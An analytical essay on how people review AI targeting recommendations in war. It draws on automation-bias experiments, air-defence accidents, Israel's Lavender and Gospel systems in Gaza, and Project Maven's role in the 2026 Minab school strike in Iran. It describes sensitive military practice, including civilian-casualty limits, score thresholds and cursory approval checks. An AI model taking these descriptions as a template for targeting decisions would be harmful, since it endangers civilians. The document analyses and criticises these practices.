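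Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in nationality, in when they took the survey and in skill. The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups, but it also cannot separate the effect of what West Point teaches from the kind of person who goes there.

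The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with accuracy. Officers who rely on a supplier's assurance that it has tested a model could make the same mistake if the supplier tested it in clear weather and they use it in a dust storm.

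### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgment to an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more reliable. In the invented example, it would raise *r*, the share of correct flags that reviewers reject, and more fighters would escape. Civilians can also die if the software correctly labels a vehicle as a bus but an officer insists that it is a launcher.

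Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's. They conclude that whatever made the cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them readier to follow correct advice. But the aversion figures count every round in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch. They apparently include people who had given the right answer in the first place, so they do not show how often people rejected good advice. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish distrust from confidence in a first answer. Skilled participants would look more "averse" on this measure because they would need to change their answers less often. It therefore remains unclear whether cadets reject good advice less often than other people.

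### Advice that nobody can check

An experiment with simulated drone strikes gave much more worrying results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 participants a series of eight images, each for about two-thirds of a second. Every image carried a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a humanlike robot gave its own answer, participants chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

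The robot warned participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. It then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 percent of trials, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. This happened even though the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. People who had first seen civilians were less likely to reverse than people who had first seen enemies, which suggests participants took the task seriously.

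Military training does not seem to explain the large difference from West Point, because the untrained public in Kahn's study also followed wrong advice far less often than Holbrook's participants did. Part of the gap arises because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed with the participant. Another likely reason is that Kahn's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's had to rely on their memory of a symbol. Holbrook's participants who changed their answer to match the robot's had started out less confident (49 out of 100) than those who kept their answer (66).

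Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but it contained no new information. An officer likewise learns little by looking at "risk score: 7" for ten minutes, but may need only ten seconds with a live picture of a launcher to spot a mistake.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A targeting program in which approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation could well have the same effect. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgment 26 percent more likely.

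Some recommendations have no right answer to check against, including many about how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied this with 62 US military cadets who worked for three months in a realistic command-and-control simulation. Each had a human or robot assistant for tasks such as validating targets. At the end, the cadets faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians to save the soldiers.

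After this advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive: 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human. The assistants then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Changing one's mind about a dilemma is not an error, and some cadets might have changed their answers anyway, since the researchers had no group that answered twice without advice. But the result makes it harder to believe that people's views about civilian risk are too settled for a recommendation to change. If software puts a strike with four expected civilian deaths at the top of a list, it could influence what an officer considers proportionate as well as what the officer believes about the target.

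### From a survey to a targeting cell

Tossell's study had the setting most like a real headquarters, but it did not test whether people notice wrong targets. Kahn's survey tested that more directly, but in conditions quite unlike those of a targeting cell. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a cadet's wrong answer could not kill anyone. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, but being several hours into a night shift with a commander waiting might make the officer less careful.

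Kahn's participants probably performed better than they would have at a Maven screen, because they committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The Maven analyst sees a yellow box and a label first, and never has to judge the shape without them.

The advice in the survey was also wrong half the time. Good targeting software should be wrong much less often, but its remaining errors could be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has accepted 200 correct labels in a row reasonably expects the next one to be correct. Better software can still mean fewer mistaken strikes overall because it makes fewer errors, but an army shouldn't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as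 before.

The survey tested only how participants responded to advice, so it could not show whether they would notice something the software had missed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters for the bus behind the launcher, which no recommendation mentions. A real cell also has some protections a lone cadet lacks, such as a second analyst, another sensor or a lawyer who asks where the information came from. These help only if the other people form their own view.

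Another difference is that organisations can tell people how to use the advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures call for more trust in the software than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from senior decisions, not from an individual operator's bias. Experiments on individual cadets cannot measure this, but there are examples in the history of air defence.

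### What happened to air-defence crews

Air-defence systems track and classify aircraft and missiles, and recommend or carry out an engagement. Their crews had to supervise automated targeting long before computer vision and language models. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined several of the worst failures.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the operation. In a third incident, a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery and destroyed it.

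The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. According to the British inquiry, the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

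The lieutenant had been taught to trust the machine and had little basis for doing anything else, so blaming the lieutenant for automation bias would leave out the army's part in the mistake. The army already knew that the Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but it kept promising a technical fix instead of explaining the weakness to its crews. It had also reduced its crews' training and experience because it was so confident in the automatic mode. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they could have focused on the types Iraq was known to have. A crew that knew all this might have hesitated.

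In a different kind of failure, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but nobody senior double-checked. Four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, the captain gave the order to fire.

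Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner. Bode and Watts, drawing on the Pentagon's investigation, write that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left this to human judgment. If they are right, the crew had no correct identification to reject. The crew did overlook correct altitude data, perhaps partly because the system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. In that case, the mistake would be as much a failure of display design as of trust in the system.

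The frigate *Sides*, which did not have Aegis, received the same radar data as the *Vincennes*, but its captain held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the *Vincennes* was fighting gunboats and the *Sides* was not. Still, it suggests that an experienced person can use knowledge of how airliners and fighters behave to resist a wrong interpretation, if the situation allows.

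Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have given crews a small but impossibly hard role. A person who mostly watches a machine gets out of practice and loses track of the situation, but must step in within seconds when the machine fails. Their explanation fits the Patriot case well. Their evidence is a weaker guide to how often review fails, because they chose incidents that ended in disaster, and a crew that noticed a wrong classification and held fire would rarely make the news.

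Air-defence crews also have less time than most targeting staff. In January 2020, an Iranian crew warned of incoming cruise missiles had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw on radar. They tried to get authorization from their superiors, could not get through, and shot down a Ukrainian airliner with 176 people on board. Staff planning to strike a parked launcher can usually wait for an answer, but if nobody has told them what their software tends to get wrong, they are no better informed about its errors than the Patriot crew was.

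### How many minutes does each target get?

The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers as well as the number of targets. If an army approves 1,000 targets a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each. With twenty reviewers on duty at all times, each target could get about 29 minutes of one person's attention. Critics of AI targeting sometimes overlook this when they treat the number of strikes as proof that nobody could have reviewed them properly.

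Keeping twenty people on duty around the clock takes sixty people in eight-hour shifts. If the army has only twenty people and each works eight hours a day, the time available for each target falls to just under ten minutes. If two people have to examine each target separately, each has just under five minutes, though the second opinion may be worth the lost time.

Averages also don't show how reviewers divide their time. If twenty people on duty all day approved 1,000 targets, they could spend five minutes on each of 900 straightforward ones and still have about four hours for each of the other hundred. But if 500 of the targets arrived in a two-hour rush, the reviewers would have less than five minutes for each of those.

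A high strike rate alone therefore does not prove shallow review, whether on the first day of US strikes on Iran or in any other campaign. A critic also needs to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they worked and what else they had to do. The reported twenty-second reviews in Gaza are more direct evidence because they concern the time spent on each target. A strike rate can still rule out some claims, such as a claim that one officer studied each of 1,000 targets a day for half an hour.

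The effect of extra time on the catch rate is less certain. Bode writes that automation bias increases under the pressure and stress typical of war. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time limits as ambiguous and suggests that their effect may depend on the task. These views are compatible, since the stress of combat involves more than time pressure. Some checks also require a minimum amount of time. For example, a reviewer who has two minutes cannot watch a house for twenty minutes to see whether children come out.

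### Targeting without the software

People also choose wrong targets without help from AI. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an example from Ray Ramos's service as a US Army Ranger. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

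All of Ramos's sources pointed in the same direction, and he trusted the people who gave him the information. His mistake looks a lot like automation bias, though no automation was involved. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting machines make the decision in close ground combat.

Neither a single incident nor the death toll from American drone strikes can provide an error rate. Holbrook and colleagues cite official reports of hundreds of civilian deaths and independent estimates in the low thousands, including hundreds of children. They attribute these deaths at least partly to human cognitive biases. But commanders may have expected some of the deaths when they approved the strikes, and the total doesn't show what share of targets were wrong. The experiments offer only a rough baseline for unaided people,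 because the tasks were artificial. In Kahn's practice rounds, with unobscured pictures and no time limit, the public got 52 percent of identifications right and the cadets 77 percent. Holbrook's participants got 72 percent right at first, on a task that the researchers had deliberately made difficult.

A fair comparison would give the same potential targets to a team with the software and a team without it, and count how many civilians each team approved as targets. If the team with the software approved fewer, it would be hard to defend the older method solely on the grounds that people do more of the work. Results from one army might not hold for another, because they would depend on how often the reviewers catch mistakes as well as on the software.

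The number of strikes would matter too. Suppose the army in the invented example could find only 500 targets without the software, and 70 percent of them were right. It would strike 350 fighters and 150 civilians. With the software and reviewers who catch 90 percent of its mistakes, 96 percent of the targets would be right, but the army would strike 26,460 fighters and 970 civilians. It would strike more than six times as many civilians by mistake, even though each strike would be much less likely to hit the wrong person.

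## What did Israel's systems in Gaza leave for people to decide?

Gaza is the best-known case of software listing people as targets in large numbers. The war began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. By 10 November, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reported attacking 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, the IDF struck roughly 100 to 120 a day, based on figures in *A mass assassination factory*, a November 2023 investigation by Israel's +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call.

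The IDF and its critics agree that people approved the strikes but disagree about what those people examined before approving them. Intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists describe checks that took seconds, while the IDF describes several stages of human review.

### What the three systems did

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender assesses people, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer when a listed person comes home. The last two rows of the table compare the officers' accounts with the IDF's published account (2024).

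| | Gospel | Lavender | "Where's Daddy?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that went in | Surveillance and other intelligence from many separate datasets | Contacts, chat groups, phones and addresses of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | Phone locations of people already on a list |
| What came out | Suggested buildings and structures | A score from 1 to 100 for how likely a person was to be a militant | An alert that a listed person had entered a home |
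| Next human step, according to officers | A brief look at the target before the attack | A check that the person was male | An officer marked the house for bombing |
| Next human step, according to the IDF | An analyst examined the suggestion and its sources, and an intelligence officer approved the target | An analyst examined the person independently, and an intelligence officer approved the target | No published description |

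The division between buildings and people may be less clear than this. The Washington Post reported, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post, that several algorithms fed their estimates into Gospel, which analysts could then query.

Gospel's suggestions included rocket launchers and tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", the army's name for high-rises and public buildings. Officers told +972 that the army struck power targets mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that the army once created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its AI-based targeting machine produced 100 a day.

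Lavender learned from examples. Human Rights Watch (2024) traced the probable method to a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Developers give the model data on people whom the army already considers militants, along with data on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The model looks for features typical of the first group and scores everyone else by how closely they match. A 2021 book by the unit's commander lists possible features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses. Outsiders cannot tell exactly which features Lavender used. If it used changes of address, the war would have made that feature less reliable, because the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people within two months.

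Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but did not confirm any other technical details. It also warned that phone location data is too imprecise to place a particular person in a particular house, and that people in a war often swap or lose their phones.

### What six officers described

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), which +972 and Local Call published in April, is the main account of the Lavender system. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms linked to AI, reprints part of it. The article relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. Four of them said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. That figure does not measure how many the army killed. A senior officer, "B.", called 37,000 the peak and said the number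 changed with the threshold for flagging someone.

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and only after lengthy cross-checking of the evidence about each one. After 7 October it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorized officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a person's score.

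If a tenth of the 37,000 were wrong, 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. But the 10 percent is the army's reported estimate from a sample taken at one time and one threshold, and the error rate among the people it bombed could well have been higher. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that with a broader definition of a Hamas operative the software began to list police officers and civil defence workers. Those extra names were probably wrong more often than the ones in the sample. The estimate also depended on what the checkers counted as affiliation, which another officer called a vague boundary.

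Before approving a junior target, B. spent about 20 seconds making sure the person was a man, for example by his voice. The army assumed any woman on the list was there by mistake, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. B. told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

That check can remove women from the list but cannot catch a male civilian. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people flagged are there by mistake, and 20 of those are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 civilian men. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from targets who had passed their phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check would miss all of these.

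B. did "dozens" of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 checks would have taken him 20 minutes. He presumably had other work, but the number of targets alone did not force him to check so quickly. He said officers made fuller checks at first and dropped them once they trusted the software.

The 20 seconds covered only the person's identity. Permission to bomb still depended on expected civilian deaths, for which the officers described limits by rank:

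- For a junior operative, one officer gave a limit of 20 civilian deaths and another gave 15. Before the war, the officers said, the army had allowed none. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again.
- For a battalion or brigade commander, the army on several occasions accepted more than 100. One officer put the number at about 300 for the strike that killed Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

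The officers said nobody weighed the importance of each junior target against the expected harm, although the law of proportionality requires that comparison. They also said that the army used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive bombs, and that these usually destroyed the whole house. Sometimes the army struck a house when the intended target was not inside, because nobody had checked again just before the strike.

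These six people were well placed to describe their orders and their own work, though six is a small number. One said he had personally authorized the bombing of hundreds of homes. Another said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. The six were in a weaker position to know what other units did, or what lawyers and senior commanders considered.

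Their accounts also conflict on how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer, "E.", said that it lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. "A." said that the limit of 20 applied for most of his service. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior militants came before the army authorized officers to rely on Lavender's lists, and Lavender mattered less to the death toll than the other accounts imply.

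### The IDF's account

The IDF rejects most of this. In a June 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026, it says it is "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law.

It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and an analyst cannot identify someone as a target solely because they appear in it. Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests objects that an analyst might research. The analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, using the original sources and any other relevant information.

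An authorized intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. Officers from other professions add operational, legal and humanitarian advice, and an operational commander, who is never the analyst, decides whether to strike. The IDF says its procedures require feasible precautions and a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and forbid strikes on whole categories of people. It argues that the tools reduce mistakes by giving analysts more relevant and more recent information.

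If officers followed these procedures, the software did little more than suggest where analysts should look. But most of the statement describes what the rules require, and the officers allege that the army approved something else in the first weeks of the war. The rules don't show whether B. spent 20 seconds or two hours on a target. The IDF also denied the allegations directly, telling +972 that no such kill list existed, that an analyst must independently examine every target, and that it assesses each attack individually. At least some of these denials contradict the officers' accounts.

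The disagreement about what Lavender is may be smaller than it looks, since a database can store scores. The IDF's statement doesn't mention scores or thresholds, but there is fairly good evidence that the software ranked people. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that Lavender gave each person a score. In 2023, a Unit 8200 officer, "Col. Yoav", also told an audience at Tel Aviv University that his staff "rank the results and determine the threshold" for a system that detects dangerous people. He did not call it Lavender, but Human Rights Watch thinks it was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

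The IDF has also changed how it describes Gospel. In November 2023, its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". By 2024, the IDF was saying that Gospel only suggested objects for research. Both descriptions could be true if the spokesperson was using "target" loosely, for something an analyst still had to examine. The officers dispute whether analysts really carried out that examination.

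### What later reporting added

In December 2024, the New York Times provided the strongest support for one part of the +972 account, the limit of 20 civilian deaths. According to a Reuters summary in The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the army gave mid-ranking officers authority, immediately after the Hamas attack, to strike a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians might die. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that the army confirmed to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but said its methods remained lawful. Neither the Times's reporting nor the army's response confirms the 20-second check or the 10 percent error rate.

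The same investigation described a daily limit on civilian deaths, which the army later removed. Ynet reported that Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, suggested officers might have read the limit as a quota. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* says the newspaper used Airwars data to show the effect of the new rules, including 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

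The estimates of civilian harm may have been another weakness. Human Rights Watch found that the source code of an IDF evacuation website contained population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census, along with data on people's movements. The organisation could not be certain how the army used the data. Reporters had seen officers use a similar map, based partly on phone signals, to judge how many residents had left an area. With the power cut off, residents' phones could die and their house could appear empty. An officer might then approve a strike that was expected to stay within the limit on civilian deaths but killed far more people than the limit allowed.

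By 2026, Abraham had gathered more witnesses. Abraham and Szor (2026) present their documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, as evidence that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. The film draws on 24 anonymous testimonies, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, objects that the film presents a system for limiting casualties as a plan for mass killing, and doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. That doubt is fair to raise about any anonymous witness, but it has less force against someone like B., who was describing his own check. The additional witnesses make it less likely that the first six were unusual, although Abraham worked on both projects.

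Lawyers have begun to treat the reported practice as a test case. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview for the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the laws of war. That finding is only as reliable as the reporting behind it, because outsiders cannot inspect the system. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the software. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used each tool. It is therefore unknown how many strikes began with a Lavender score, or how many of the dead it had wrongly flagged.

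### Human policy or loss of control?

David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, thinks critics attribute too much to the software. "If things are going wrong, it's because human beings have the wrong rules," he told The National (2024).

Much of the evidence supports him. By the officers' account, people decided to make every junior militant a target, to strike them at home, to use unguided bombs and to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each militant. People also set Lavender's threshold and limited the human check to the target's sex. According to one officer who worked with the team that trained the model, they also included civil defence workers among the examples of Hamas operatives, which made Lavender more likely to flag other civilians with similar communication patterns.

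The order of events supports the same conclusion. The army raised the limit on civilian deaths immediately after the attack, about two weeks before it reportedly authorized officers to rely on Lavender's lists. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed were power targets, which did not depend on scoring individuals. The army's strikes on the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, show how much the rules had changed. In 2014, it phoned the neighbours and hit the roof with a small warning strike first. In 2023, it gave no warning, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. The army did not need software to identify him, because it had known who he was since at least 2014.

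The software still mattered. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay that calls the war a genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI provided the means to carry out what politicians intended. He cites a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told him to "bring down buildings".

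Ben Daniel's argument is convincing for junior militants. B. said the army had not routinely tracked them before the war and did not know who they were. Commanders could order strikes on all of them, but the order would have been mostly impossible to carry out without a quick way to produce names. Ben Daniel's argument is weaker for the bombing as a whole, because an army that only wants to bring down buildings does not need a score for each resident.

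Omand's argument also leaves out who was on the list. If the officers are right, commanders controlled how many people the army attacked, where and with what bombs. They could lower the threshold in the morning, or cut the limit on civilian deaths to five and raise it again. But no one decided that a particular man was a fighter. A man who had borrowed his brother's phone could get a high score and pass the voice check, and an officer could then approve the bombing of his home without anyone considering whether he belonged to Hamas. Commanders still controlled the system, but they had stopped requiring officers to make that judgment, and could have required it again at any time.

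B. defended the arrangement by saying that everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is serious, because grief and anger can badly distort judgment, but it is a better argument for giving the officer a score than for removing the officer's examination of the evidence. The older process had also required more than one soldier's opinion, since staff had to cross-check the evidence before adding anyone to the list.

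In the IDF's account, people had much more control. If analysts examined every target independently and commanders weighed the harm of every strike, people made each of the judgments that the officers say they skipped. In that case the IDF could not blame the civilian deaths on faulty software either, because its commanders would have known whom they were attacking and roughly how many other people were likely to die.

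## What do US strikes in Iran, Syria and Somalia show?

The Israeli officers could say how many seconds they spent on each name, but the public evidence on American strikes is mostly target counts, leaked findings and survivors' accounts. That evidence supports firm conclusions about the harm more often than about the software.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to AFP's explainer *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). By CSIS's count, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The total reached 13,000 after one month, according to Newsweek's analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about 430 a day, almost exactly the rate the IDF reported for its first five weeks in Gaza.

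O'Connor writes that Maven helped with the first day's strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell AFP how Maven had performed. Pigman therefore treats its central role in the pace of the strikes as an assumption. The assumption is reasonable, but an air force with enough aircraft and a list of sites compiled over years could also strike quickly without AI. For fixed sites such as bases, Maven may only have organised targets that analysts had already identified. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published how many of the 13,000 targets were first detected by an algorithm.

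Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, is now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and spoke as an outside analyst who had not worked on these strikes. He said that the systems' main purpose was to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His point implies that people still have to decide whether striking another 400 targets would help to end the war, because a ranked list of targets does not include that judgment. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

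### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). By 11 March, Turse had reported in *Pentagon Report* (2026) an early Pentagon finding that a US missile hit the school because of a "targeting error". In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to a US missile.

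Early counts of the dead ranged from 168 to 175 or more. The Minab prosecutor's final figure is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Shalev's (2026) *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The Associated Press called the strike the deadliest reported of the war in Frankel's (2026) *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*.

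The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall between them appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to a New York Times report relayed by Crust News, the Pentagon's preliminary finding was that CENTCOM got the target's coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose outdated records treated the building as belonging to the base.

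Some people in the US government may have known that the target was a school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, published in September and based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The American military therefore had the correct information for seven years, but it never reached the people who chose the target. Article 36 had this kind of failure in mind when it insisted that information must come together somewhere.

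A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that US forces had targeted the school building intentionally, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). Forces can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school, and the mission's other findings concern carelessness. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's view that US forces acted recklessly.

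The case could therefore depend on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, which is unsettled. No court has ruled on the case. The UN mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the one a criminal trial requires, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA notes in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

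The Pentagon's own findings would be more useful for understanding the software's role. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings that month, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

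### What part did Maven play at Minab?

Bloomberg's sources say overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Erfan relays their account that the order for an extensive opening assault left staff far less time to finalise targets than in past wars. With Maven, they built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

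| Statement | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Pentagon inquiry, as CENTCOM's commander described it | Established |
| The target record was years out of date | Satellite images and press reports of the preliminary finding | Well supported, though the Pentagon has not published its findings |
| Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists faster | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg | Reported |
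| Staff relied on Maven to catch stale records | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg | Reported |
| Maven's image recognition picked out the school as a target | None made public | Not shown |
| With more time, somebody would have noticed the school | The 2018 image and the analyst's note of 2019 | Plausible inference |

Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, goes further than this evidence. The wall was built before Project Maven existed, and the database error would have been there whatever software the staff used. Matthew Fecteau, an army officer, similarly wrote in June in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that AI was probably not the source of the failure. He said people had still validated the strike with satellite images and intelligence reviews, but he gave no source for that and wrote before Bloomberg's investigation. The two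 accounts could both be true, because people who review an old image can approve it in good faith.

Fecteau is probably right about where the error began, but that does not explain why nobody caught it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people missed it because the software gave no alert, a form of automation bias that psychologists call an omission error. Some staff may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, when the software was apparently not checking that.

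Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Erfan's view that this is close to an admission seems too strong, because a company can sensibly improve a product after an accident it did not cause. But the change shows that such a check was technically possible, so it is important to know whether anyone had told CENTCOM's staff that Maven lacked it.

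Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The strike on the school in Minab supports their warning, but speed explains only part of what went wrong. An approver who had an hour but only the outdated record would still have approved the strike. Extra time would have saved the children only if somebody had used it to look at a recent picture. The United States chose when to start the war and the school was a fixed site, so staff could have checked the building at any point in the preceding years.

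### A correct detection in Barisha

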